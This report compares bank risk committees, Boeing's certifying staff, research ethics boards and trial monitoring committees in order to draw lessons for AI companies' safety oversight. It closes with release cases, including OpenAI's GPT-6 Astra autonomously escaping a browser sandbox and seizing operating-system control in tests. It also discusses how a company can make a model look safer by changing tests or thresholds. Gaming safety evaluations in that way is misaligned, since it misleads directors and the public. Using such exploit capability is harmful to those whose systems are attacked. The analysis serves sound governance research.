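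The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the risk committee of a bank with $100 billion or more in assets to report directly to the full board. The committee must meet and review a report from the chief risk officer at least once a quarter, and it must keep full records, including of its decisions. At least one member must have experience managing risk.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires the chief risk officer to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, so a chief executive who dislikes a warning can't keep it from the directors just by ignoring it. The bank must also set the officer's pay in a way that doesn't discourage an objective view of the risks. But the rules don't require a bank to let the officer or the committee veto a particular loan or trade.

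### Powerful risk officers and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed banks that together held 78% of US bank assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank every year on an index with six parts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive of the bank
- whether the officer was among its five best-paid executives
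- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average one

Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on such a day. From 1995 to 2010, a bank whose index was one standard deviation higher (a fairly large step up) had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the method. For the average bank, that would mean a fall of roughly 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. Banks with a high index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits during it.

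The improvement is modest but worth having, and a little surprising because many of the committees looked weak. In about 69% of the yearly observations, no independent director on the risk committee had any experience in finance.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at who the risk officer reported to. They compared how 372 US banks were set up in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 38%. Neither having a risk committee nor having the risk officer on the executive board made a significant difference to returns. In a smaller sample of 85 mostly larger banks, those whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the rest, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive did worse.

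Only seven of the 85 banks had an officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. A couple of unusual banks could therefore have decided this result, which is the one advocates of independence would most like to rely on.

Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and did worse by some of their calculations. They suggested that boards had pushed managers to maximise shareholder returns before the crisis, and that the risks managers took to do so later turned out badly. Independence from the chief executive does not necessarily make a director cautious. If the director is loyal to shareholders who want growth, independence may even make the company bolder.

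### When the law forced banks to have a committee

A bank that chooses to appoint a powerful risk officer may have been careful already. Dodd-Frank let researchers get around this problem by imposing committees and officers on banks that had not wanted them.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared these banks with others that were already complying when the law passed. Both groups went through the same stress tests and other reforms, so any extra change in the first group should be due to the new committee or officer. They also compared banks just above the size threshold with banks just below it. In their sample of 94 banks, they found strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed, but no evidence that the committees or officers were the reason.

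Their later version extended the data to 2018. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes its 120 tests, which used several measures of risk. Having a new committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the tests, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in the other 83%. Even if committees and officers had no effect, chance would produce a few significant results in each direction. The 14% looks like more than chance, but the tests reuse the same banks, so it is weak evidence that oversight increased risk.

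The results are less informative about the very largest banks, many of which had committees before the law. Too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to use the second method on risk officers.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) also found that setting up a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. The version published in 2026 separated banks that chose to have a committee from banks that the law forced to have one. Risk did not fall in the forced group. The voluntary group had smaller losses on its worst days, though its share prices were more volatile overall. Its results were better when more of the committee's members had expertise in risk. Raising the share of experts from none to half was associated with a fall in bad loans of 0.25% of the bank's assets. Bad loans at banks with a committee averaged 0.5% of assets in 2006.

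In 2017, one of the four researchers also interviewed the chairs of risk committees, including those at 14 banks. The chairs dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, often without the chief executive present, which suggests that they did more than approve whatever management proposed. But when asked how often they disagreed with management over risk policy, their answers averaged 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Managers may have learned not to propose things that the committee would reject, or the committee may rarely have objected to anything. The chairs were also describing their own work, and may have been reluctant to say that they simply approved management's proposals.

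They reported spending about half of their meeting time on regulators' requirements. A committee that exists because of a law can spend so much time showing that it complies that it has little left for risks that no rule covers.

### Why the studies disagree

A comparison between banks can mislead if careful banks are more likely to appoint a powerful risk officer. Suppose the shares of 50 careful banks fall by 4% on a bad day, and those of 50 bold banks fall by 5%. Forty of the careful banks have a powerful risk officer, but only ten of the bold ones do, and the officers have no effect. The banks with an officer would still lose 4.2% on average, against 4.8% for the others, and a researcher might credit the officers with the 12.5% smaller loss.

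Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this problem after Russia's 1998 debt crisis. Banks that had suffered badly in the crisis tended to have weaker controls in later years, and did not strengthen them faster than other banks. To deal with the problem, the researchers compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes any permanent differences in caution between banks. The association with lower risk was larger in this comparison. The comparison can't rule out that a bank's managers became alarmed, cut its risks and promoted its risk officer in the same year, but after further tests Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that this could not explain the whole result.

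The studies also measured different things. As Balasubramanyan and colleagues pointed out, Ellul and Yerramilli defined a risk officer so broadly that a chief lending officer with duties across the whole bank could count as one. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a risk officer, so they compared banks by the officer's rank and pay and by the committee's experience and activity. The studies of Dodd-Frank tested whether having a committee or officer at all made a difference. Both results can be right, because creating a post may help a bank only if colleagues have to take the person in it seriously.

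It is also debatable whether a good committee should reduce risk. Banks make money by taking risks, and Stulz and colleagues argue that a committee serves shareholders by making sure the bank is paid enough for the risks it takes. Directors who trust the bank's measurements may reasonably let it take more risk. When Stulz and colleagues measured the return on a bank's shares relative to their volatility, which fits this aim, banks whose voluntary committees had more expertise did better.

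Risk officers may sometimes encourage the risks they are supposed to limit. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Dobbin (2017) and his co-authors Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung examined why banks bought so many new and untested derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. They proposed that the officers arrived aiming to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and saw derivatives as a way to do it. In a release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell added that other managers may have let down their guard once an officer was responsible for risk. This second effect is hard to prove because there is no record of when a manager becomes less careful.

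Together, the studies give little support to the idea that merely having a separate committee makes a bank safer, and moderate support to the idea that rank, expertise and perhaps a direct line to the board help. *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance*, by Baugh, Ege and Yust, is consistent with this. It found that banks that disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls between 2005 and 2017 later took more risk and performed worse.

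### Eight months without a chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had a risk committee the whole time it was getting into trouble. Its assets tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, to more than $200 billion, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve's inspector general put the estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion, according to the legal research site beSpacific.

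SVB had no chief risk officer for much of the time when it most needed one. Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023) reported that Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April 2022 and left the company in October. Kim Olson took over in December. The law required a bank of SVB's size to have a risk officer, but the job still went unfilled for months.

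That April, in a review of the failure led by its vice chair Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve Board (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers first, for failing to manage their risks. It also blamed the Federal Reserve's own supervisors, who had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had done too little about those they found.

The risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. But according to the review, managers' updates to the board did not properly highlight the bank's problems with liquidity, its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back, until November 2022. Executives had little financial incentive to raise the subject earlier, because their pay depended on short-term profits and share returns and included no measure of risk.

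The bank's handling of interest rates was worse. It used a model to estimate how much a rise in rates would reduce its long-term value, and the results had repeatedly exceeded the bank's own limits since 2017. In April 2022 the managers changed the model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer. The estimated loss fell, although the bank had not sold any bonds to reduce the risk. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* noted that, around the time the risk officer left, the bank had hired a consultant to produce a report rating its deposits safer.

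A good risk officer might have challenged the new assumption, or at least made sure the committee understood what had changed. But the bank had been breaking its limits for years while it still had a risk officer, so the vacancy cannot explain everything. Nobody with the power to enforce the limits had been willing to make the bank give up profits to meet them.

Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023) reports that Signature Bank and First Republic, which failed in the same spring, also had separate risk committees. The article describes an argument by Richard Cassin, who suspects that other directors stop thinking about risk because they assume the committee is doing it. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) made a similar point about JPMorgan Chase, which had both a committee and a risk officer when it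 lost $6 billion on a trading strategy that year. These examples show that the arrangement can fail, but not that it is useless. Nearly every large bank now has a risk committee, so nearly all large bank failures would happen at banks with one, whether or not the committees help.

### Boeing's certifying staff

Some employees at Boeing have a more direct way to say no, because parts of the work can't go ahead without their signature. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify that an aircraft is safe, doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every design, so it lets Boeing choose employees to do some of the checking and sign documents on its behalf. This gives the employees unusual power for an embedded safety team, but Boeing pays them, and since 2009 they have reported to company managers. Under the older system, the Boeing engineers who did this work reported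 directly to FAA specialists.

Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while it was seeking certification for the 737 MAX. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later obtained the results.

The 737 MAX had new flight software that could push the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software came on unexpectedly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but House investigators found no sign that any of them had told the agency. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

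These employees had knowledge that a board lacks, and some of them also had formal authority. That wasn't enough, because refusing to sign, or even passing on bad news, meant causing trouble for the people who decided their pay and their next job.

### Boeing's directors, before and after

Before the crashes, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for the safety of its aircraft. Its audit committee dealt with risk, mainly financial. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to sue the directors for breaching their duty of oversight. Based on board records the shareholders had obtained, the court found it reasonable to infer that the board had no regular time for discussing safety, had no way to receive employees' safety complaints, and heard about safety only when managers chose to raise it.

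The directors' response to the first crash was no better. They first discussed it together more than three weeks later, on an optional call. They let management decide whether to keep the aircraft flying, and management was treating the crash largely as a public relations problem. The second crash came less than four months after the call. The directors settled the suit for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

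From 2019, Boeing had both designs. It created a board committee on aerospace safety in August, five months after the second crash. Around the same time, it set up a central safety organisation and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of the business units.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Accident investigators found that factory workers had removed the panel to repair something nearby and put it back without four bolts, and that Boeing had no record of the work. The board committee had existed for more than four years by then. Directors who meet a few times a year will not notice a missing bolt, but they could have noticed a pattern of missing paperwork if somebody had been counting the cases and had told them. The accident shows the committee's limits, but it doesn't prove that the committee failed,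 because we can't know how many other faults its work prevented.

In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes issued its report, having reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. It found that Boeing's new arrangements for managing its certifying employees had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish these employees, particularly through their salaries and their ranking for layoffs, and the panel concluded that this affected the employees' ability to do their job. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over Boeing's safety culture.

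The FAA has also alleged a specific case of pressure. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the agency, a Boeing employee had pressed one of the certifying staff to approve a 737 MAX so the company could deliver it on schedule, even though the certifier had decided the aircraft did not meet the required standards.

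Boeing's experience counts against both designs. Staff who understood the danger were afraid of their managers, and the directors did not ask about it, even though they had nothing to fear from those managers. Adding the committee seems to have helped somewhat with the directors' failure to ask, and changing who managed the staff helped somewhat with the staff's fear. The firmest restraint after the 2024 accident came from an outside regulator, the FAA, which refused to let Boeing build more than 38 of the aircraft a month until the company had improved its quality control.

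### Which lessons fit an AI company

The bank studies suggest asking how much standing an AI company's safety committee or responsible officer has, not just whether the company has one. Most items in Ellul and Yerramilli's index would work at an AI company with little change, such as whether the head of safety is an executive and among the best paid, and whether anyone on the board's committee has done this kind of work before. OpenAI's committee now includes Paul Christiano, and appointments like his were associated with better results at banks. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the head of safety is among the best paid at most AI companies. Listed companies in the United States generally have to publish what their highest-paid executives earn, so Anthropic's filings may eventually show whether its Responsible Scaling Officer is among them.

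Reporting lines are just as easy to copy. Under the bank rule, the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would answer to the Safety and Security Committee as well as to the company's leadership, and the company would have to set the chair's pay so that it did not reward favourable verdicts. Given the Boeing panel's findings, the committee should probably approve that pay itself and have a say in any layoffs on the safety team.

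An AI company should also decide in advance what happens if a senior safety post becomes vacant. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer left and nobody took over for eight months, the chief executive might in effect decide on releases alone or with a stand-in who hoped to get the job. The board could choose the stand-in, or bar the company from releasing a significantly more capable model until the post is filled.

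Silicon Valley Bank's deposit model has a close parallel in AI. A company can make a model look safer by retraining it or adding safeguards, but also by changing the test, the threshold or the assumptions about what an attacker could do. Some of these changes are justified, but directors who see only the final result can't tell whether the model improved or the measurement changed. Whenever staff change a method, a committee should therefore ask for results under both the old method and the new one.

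The comparison with banks fails because a committee overseeing AI releases has to protect more than shareholders. A bank's shareholders bear much of the loss when a risk goes wrong, so a committee that looks after their interests will prevent some disasters. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection with the company. A committee could do everything that Stulz and colleagues expect of it and still approve a release that was a good bet for shareholders but terrible for everybody else. OpenAI's rule that directors may consider only the mission in matters of safety is meant to address this problem, but the bank studies can't show whether such a rule works.

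The bank studies also provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. Every bank has days when its shares fall sharply, so the researchers could observe thousands of such days. Nobody will be able to run the same tests on leading AI companies, because there are only a handful of them and the accident that matters most has not happened.

Boeing's certifying staff had the backing of a regulator that could fine the company for pressuring them, yet nearly four in ten still felt undue pressure. No US agency has given safety staff at AI companies its authority to approve a model, so an AI company should not assume that its own staff feel less pressure. It could find out with an anonymous survey, provided the results go to the directors as well as to the managers the staff are describing.

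## Does a binding veto get used? Research ethics boards

Boeing's certifying staff could withhold a signature, but their managers set their pay. The members of an institutional review board, the committee that must approve research on human subjects, usually have more freedom to refuse. If they refuse a study, the institution running it cannot overrule them. Few bodies at AI companies have similar power. Review boards have had it for about half a century and review thousands of studies a year, so there is a long record of how they use it.

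Congress required ethics boards for federally funded medical research in 1974. Two years earlier, the press had revealed that the US Public Health Service was studying syphilis in Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama, without offering them penicillin, by then the standard treatment.

### One study, from submission to yearly review

Suppose a doctor at a university hospital wants to test a new asthma drug on 200 patients. She writes a protocol that sets out who can take part, what dose they will get and how she will monitor them. She sends it to the research ethics board with the consent form patients will sign.

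The board has at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other connection to the hospital. Because the drug carries more than minimal risk, a majority of them must meet to discuss it, without anyone with a conflict of interest. They must decide whether the doctor has kept the risks as low as she can, whether the likely benefits justify them, whether she is choosing patients fairly, and whether the consent form tells patients what they need to know.

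The board can approve the study, refuse it or require changes. Here it asks her to exclude people with severe asthma, add a breathing test after each dose and rewrite part of the consent form. She makes the changes, the board approves the study, and she can start recruiting.

She still needs the board's approval to change the protocol, unless a patient is in immediate danger. She must also report unexpected problems, and the board reviews the study at least once a year. It can suspend or end approval if she breaks its conditions or patients suffer unexpected serious harm.

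The hospital's managers may reject a study that the board has approved, perhaps because it costs too much. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* does not allow them to approve one that the board has not approved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same rule for trials of the products it regulates. Research without federal money or an FDA-regulated product can fall outside both rules.

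### What happens when nobody answers

The rule covers any study the board has not approved, including those it has never considered, so the doctor can't begin if the application sits unread or the board postpones its meeting. Approval also expires. If the board misses the date for its yearly review, the research must generally stop, except where stopping would be bad for patients already taking part.

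If the FDA reviewed the same asthma drug, the trial would go ahead by default. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the agency receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. So an FDA scientist with doubts has to get the agency to act within a month, while an ethics board with doubts only has to withhold its approval.

An approval rule also makes it harder to keep information from reviewers. If Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India had needed approval from OpenAI's independent directors, running it without telling them would have clearly broken the rules.

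Approval can be easier than refusal, though. For low-risk studies, one experienced member can review an application alone. Under the FDA rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, that member may approve the study, but only the full board may refuse it.

### Few refusals and many conditions

Ethics boards rarely refuse a study outright. In the year to March 2024, committees in England first asked for changes or more information on 608 drug trials, then approved 574 (94%) and refused 27 (4%), according to the Health Research Authority's *Annual report research ethics committees RECs England*. An Italian committee rejected 20 of 822 protocols (2.4%) between 2014 and 2018, according to *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity*. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that none of 138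 protocols were rejected.

Requests for changes are far more common. In England, full committees first gave a provisional opinion on 70% of the applications they reviewed for other kinds of research, meaning that they wanted something changed or explained. A study of British committees, *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*, found that they asked about nine in ten applicants for revisions, with more than six requests each on average. In the United States, the AAUP's *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research* cites a study for the National Institutes of Health in which boards approved fewer than 20% of proposals as submitted.

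So boards use their veto constantly, but mostly to delay a study until the researcher changes the plan. A researcher who can't start without approval will usually make the changes. Some researchers may never submit a plan they expect the board to refuse, and those plans don't appear in any statistics.

A low refusal rate could also mean that boards will approve almost anything once the paperwork is in order. Charles Lidz and colleagues found some evidence for this when they observed 104 reviews by 20 boards at large US medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but in half of the reviews they did not compare the proposed study's risks with its benefits. When a proposed study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not cover ways to reduce that risk.

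Another paper, *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, followed two studies through review by 35 boards. About a third of the boards' 65 requests about consent forms concerned readability, grammar and usage. Patients need a form they can understand, but correcting a sentence is easier than judging a risk. An AI committee with a veto could slip into the same habit, editing a model's safety report without asking whether the company should release the model.

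### The same study before different committees

If committees applied a common standard, they would reach similar decisions on the same study. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) compared three exercises in which several English committees considered one application.

| Study | Committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 asked for changes, 6 refused |
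| Sleep boxes for newborns who share their parents' bed | 20 | 15 asked for changes, 5 refused |
| Whether to stop feeding premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 approved in the end, 3 refused |

In the herbal medicine exercise, the committees raised 130 different points, but only eight of these were raised by more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why some committees refused while others asked for changes. Committees in the first two exercises could not question the researchers, which may have made them more negative. In the third, the committees didn't know they were part of a comparison, and researchers were available to answer questions. All three refusals came from committees that objected to enrolling babies by default and leaving parents to opt out.

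Inconsistent decisions weaken a veto if a refused applicant can try another committee. Six of the 15 committees, or 40%, refused the herbal medicine study. If committees decided independently, two in a row would refuse it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and three in a row about 6% of the time. The true figures would be higher, because an obvious flaw would worry every committee.

In England, an applicant whose study is refused can appeal to one other committee. Of the seven who did so in 2023/24, four won approval, one was refused again and two had to submit a new application. In the United States, a company can often take a refused study to another board. The FDA considered making applicants disclose earlier reviews but dropped the idea in 2006. AI companies could easily adopt such a rule. A company that had three evaluators assess a model would have to show its board all three assessments,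 including any unfavorable ones.

### A fake device and three real boards

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how carefully boards check what applicants tell them. Its investigators invented a medical company and a device to help women heal after surgery (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). The device resembled several that the FDA lists as posing a significant risk. The investigators forged a medical licence and a CV for their researcher, then applied to three commercial boards that asked for little paperwork at the start.

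One board asked for a simpler consent form and then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had claimed that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and the board did not check this in the agency's public database. It also never asked for the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned.

The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One board wanted to see the animal results, and a member of the other called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

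Kutz's team also set up a fake review board, with a mailbox for an office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. The health department registered the fake board without checking whether it existed. Three employees were handling about 300 registrations a month, along with 300 other applications.

ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* named Coast IRB, in Colorado, as the board that approved the device. Coast agreed to stop taking new studies of FDA-regulated products and later closed.

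The test covered only three boards, chosen for their light paperwork, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. But it does expose a weakness in any approval rule, which ensures that reviewers receive an application but not that the application is true. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence or CV. Two held up the study by asking for evidence for the applicant's claims, which an AI committee could also do.

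### When the applicant chooses and pays the reviewer

Commercial boards have grown since that test. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that independent boards, which don't belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 25% of a large group of US drug studies in 2012 and 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have exaggerated the increase, because it disrupted research at universities and hospitals. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the studies that went to independent boards.

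A company that wants to run a trial can choose one of these boards and pay for the review. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pressure for profit or speed could make boards with private equity investors focus less on possible harm. A large review firm can afford to lose a client over one refusal, but the client can go to an obvious rival.

University boards have conflicts too, since universities depend on research funding. GAO cited a 2015 survey of academic board members in which 25% of those with a conflict of interest had voted on a study affected by that conflict. Independent boards are probably less exposed to an institution's internal politics, as the think tank IFP argues, but they can still want to please a customer.

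Some independent boards forbid members to own shares in the firm and keep sales staff out of meetings. AI companies also choose most of their outside evaluators, and they could ask for similar separation. But some experts told GAO there was little evidence that the recommended safeguards lead to more ethical decisions or better protection.

Federal inspectors don't check boards very often either. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections completed 88 inspections in the 12 years to 2021, reaching about 5% of the boards it oversees. The FDA averaged 133 a year, and found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections and in 7% of those at independent boards. Inspectors mainly check whether boards follow the rules, and neither agency had assessed how well boards protect people.

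As of December 2025, the FDA planned to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, according to GAO. The Office for Human Research Protections reported that staff cuts were slowing its own improvements. The agencies had consulted experts on how to measure boards' effectiveness but had not adopted new measures.

### Committees that can see the results but only advise

An ethics board approves a trial before anyone knows how it will turn out. In many large trials, neither the patients nor the people running the trial know who is getting the new drug, so they might not notice if it was causing a few extra deaths. A data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and statisticians from outside the trial, can notice this because it sees unblinded results, which compare the treatment groups while the trial is still running.

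These committees usually have no veto. They recommend that a trial continue, change or stop, and the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) decides.

In 2006, Pfizer was testing a cholesterol drug called torcetrapib on about 15,000 people. The monitoring committee found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with a standard drug, compared with 51 among those taking the standard drug alone. If torcetrapib had no effect on deaths, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. On 2 December the committee recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug the same day. The company had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, and its chief executive had praised the drug to investors two days earlier.

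Committees usually agree on thresholds for stopping before they see any results, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A committee that checks five times, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has about a 14% chance overall of seeing a difference where none exists. AI companies also test a model many times during development, and could agree beforehand on which results would make them stop.

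A stopping threshold doesn't settle every case. In a US trial of oestrogen in 10,739 women who had had hysterectomies, results in late 2003 suggested that the hormone increased strokes without preventing heart disease. No stopping threshold had been crossed, and the monitoring committee was divided over whether to stop. The National Institutes of Health, which sponsored the trial, ended the treatment in early 2004, about a year ahead of schedule. The sponsor was more cautious than some of its advisers, perhaps partly because it wasn't selling a product.

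A monitoring committee can also dispute what a company tells the public. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring committee objected that the company had used outdated results, and a US government institute published the committee's concern within a day. AstraZeneca soon revised the figure to 76%.

A sponsor has strong reasons to accept such advice. The committee has seen evidence the sponsor hasn't, and a sponsor that continues after a written warning will have to explain itself if more patients die. The FDA advises sponsors to report recommendations made for safety reasons, and ethics boards can suspend the trial. Perhaps most importantly, a drug company needs the FDA to trust the trial, because it can't sell the drug without the agency's approval. An AI company in the United States generally doesn't need such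 approval to sell a model, so it has less to lose by ignoring its advisers.

### Measurable delays and unmeasured benefits

Critics of ethics boards can cite figures for the delays that boards cause. A US study of 263 boards, cited by GAO, found that full reviews took an average of about 25 days at government boards and 44 at university boards. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* estimated that a sepsis study lost a total of 74 months of recruitment to slow approvals in nine countries. Such delays can harm patients by making them wait longer for treatments that work.

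The benefits are much harder to measure. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, examined 198 articles and noted that researchers had no agreed criteria for judging ethics review. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* summarises a systematic review of 43 studies of US boards, covering topics such as membership, cost and differences between boards. The review offered more support for complaints about inconsistency and delay than for claims that boards protect participants. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, found that good measures of quality were still hard to find.

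Ethics boards have also failed. In 2002, a 47-year-old man died during a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug. Kutz reported that the board had not made sure participants knew about serious side effects listed on the drug's warning label.

The critics are right that nobody has shown how much harm the boards prevent, but they may still prevent some. A board that makes a doctor exclude vulnerable patients from a study may save a life without anyone knowing whose. Researchers can't easily compare studies that a board reviewed with similar studies that none did, because the law requires review for most risky studies.

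Delay is easier to limit than the critics sometimes suggest. English committees have 60 days to give an opinion on a drug trial, and in 2023/24 they met that limit in 98% of cases. According to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review*, UK committees took a median of 28 or 29 days in 2025, depending on who sponsored the study. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about four weeks after the company's first public warning, so a binding review that started with the warning might have added little delay.

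### From a protocol to a model

Ethics boards can refuse a study more easily than an AI committee could refuse a release. UK committees gave 3,990 final opinions in 2025, and a refusal mainly affects one research team. An AI company may release only a few major models a year, and much of its revenue can depend on each. A committee that refused one would be in conflict with almost everyone at the company, and its members would have had little practice at refusing.

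Ethics boards also have legal backing. A hospital that ignores its board can lose federal research money or face action from the FDA, while an AI company that ignores its safety committee may be breaking only its own policy. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its agreement with California recognises its committee's power to halt a release.

A board reading a protocol also knows much more about what will happen. The asthma researcher commits herself to one drug, a set dose and 200 patients, whereas customers will find uses for a general-purpose model that its makers did not foresee. A company could narrow the question by asking its committee to approve a particular release, specifying who gets the model, which tools it can use and which safeguards apply. The company would then need the committee's approval to change any of these. Reviewing the changes could be a lot of work. In 2023/24,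 English committees reviewed 6,181 substantial amendments to existing studies, compared with 2,445 new applications at full meetings.

Drug trials also expose people to risk in stages. The earliest usually involve fewer than 100 people, and the large ones that follow may involve up to about 3,000. An AI company can also begin with a small group of testers, but its public release may reach millions within days. Those users haven't signed a consent form, and others at risk may never have used the model. This is a reason to make an AI release harder to get approved than a trial, even though delay would cost the company more.

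Requiring approval would also give managers a reason to send the committee test results promptly, because being slow would delay their own product.

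## Who stopped or allowed AI releases, case by case

An ethics board must keep minutes and give researchers its decisions in writing. When an AI company holds back a model, outsiders usually get a blog post and perhaps an interview. From these they can learn what was wrong with the model, but seldom who insisted on stopping it.

In 2026 Anthropic withheld one prominent model from the public, and OpenAI delayed another and cancelled a third. OpenAI had also released a model in 2024 after hurried testing, and an update to it in 2025 after some testers said something felt wrong. A board committee would show its value most clearly by stopping a release that management wanted, but there is no public evidence that one did so in any of these cases. The committees may still have acted, since the companies rarely publish what their directors asked for.

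The closest case on record is the two delays that OpenAI's committee requested, according to Zico Kolter. He testified about them in May 2026, so they cannot be among the stops that OpenAI announced that August and September. The committee's requests met no pushback, so management was presumably willing to wait.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Mythos through a data leak, which Fortune (2026) reported in March. Anthropic officially announced the model in April and called it a "step change" in capabilities. The company considered models of this class too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding security weaknesses. Instead, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations through an initiative called Project Glasswing.

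The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to organisations that already had the preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to offering a public version. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the two models are identical except for limits on what Fable's users can do, which are meant to keep ordinary programmers from using it to hack infrastructure or get answers about sensitive biology.

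Anthropic delayed public access until it had safeguards it trusted, and it judged for itself whether they were good enough. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would ordinarily have made both decisions. It is not publicly known what each of them wanted or who first argued for holding the model back.

The cost is also hard to estimate. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its strongest model while it was preparing to sell shares to investors. But the restriction was also a sign to those investors, and to large companies worried about hackers, that Anthropic had an exceptionally powerful model. Fortune noted that the public release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share offering. A sceptic could see a connection, but the timing alone is weak evidence because filings and launches both take a long time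 to prepare.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 had two causes. The attack on Hugging Face led to a two-week pause in training, which covered some of the work on Astra, and tests of Astra led OpenAI to delay the release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what alarmed the testers. Internal experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and in the core of an operating system. They could supervise for safety but not give it ideas, and Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had broken out of the browser's sandbox, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. They asked it to try again on the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

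Irregular, an outside security lab, got less clear-cut results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 hacking challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical capability concerns hardened systems, so the company could have used this result as an excuse to put Astra in the lower class. It chose the higher one, although its own experts had watched Astra break into a browser, which would have been hard to dismiss.

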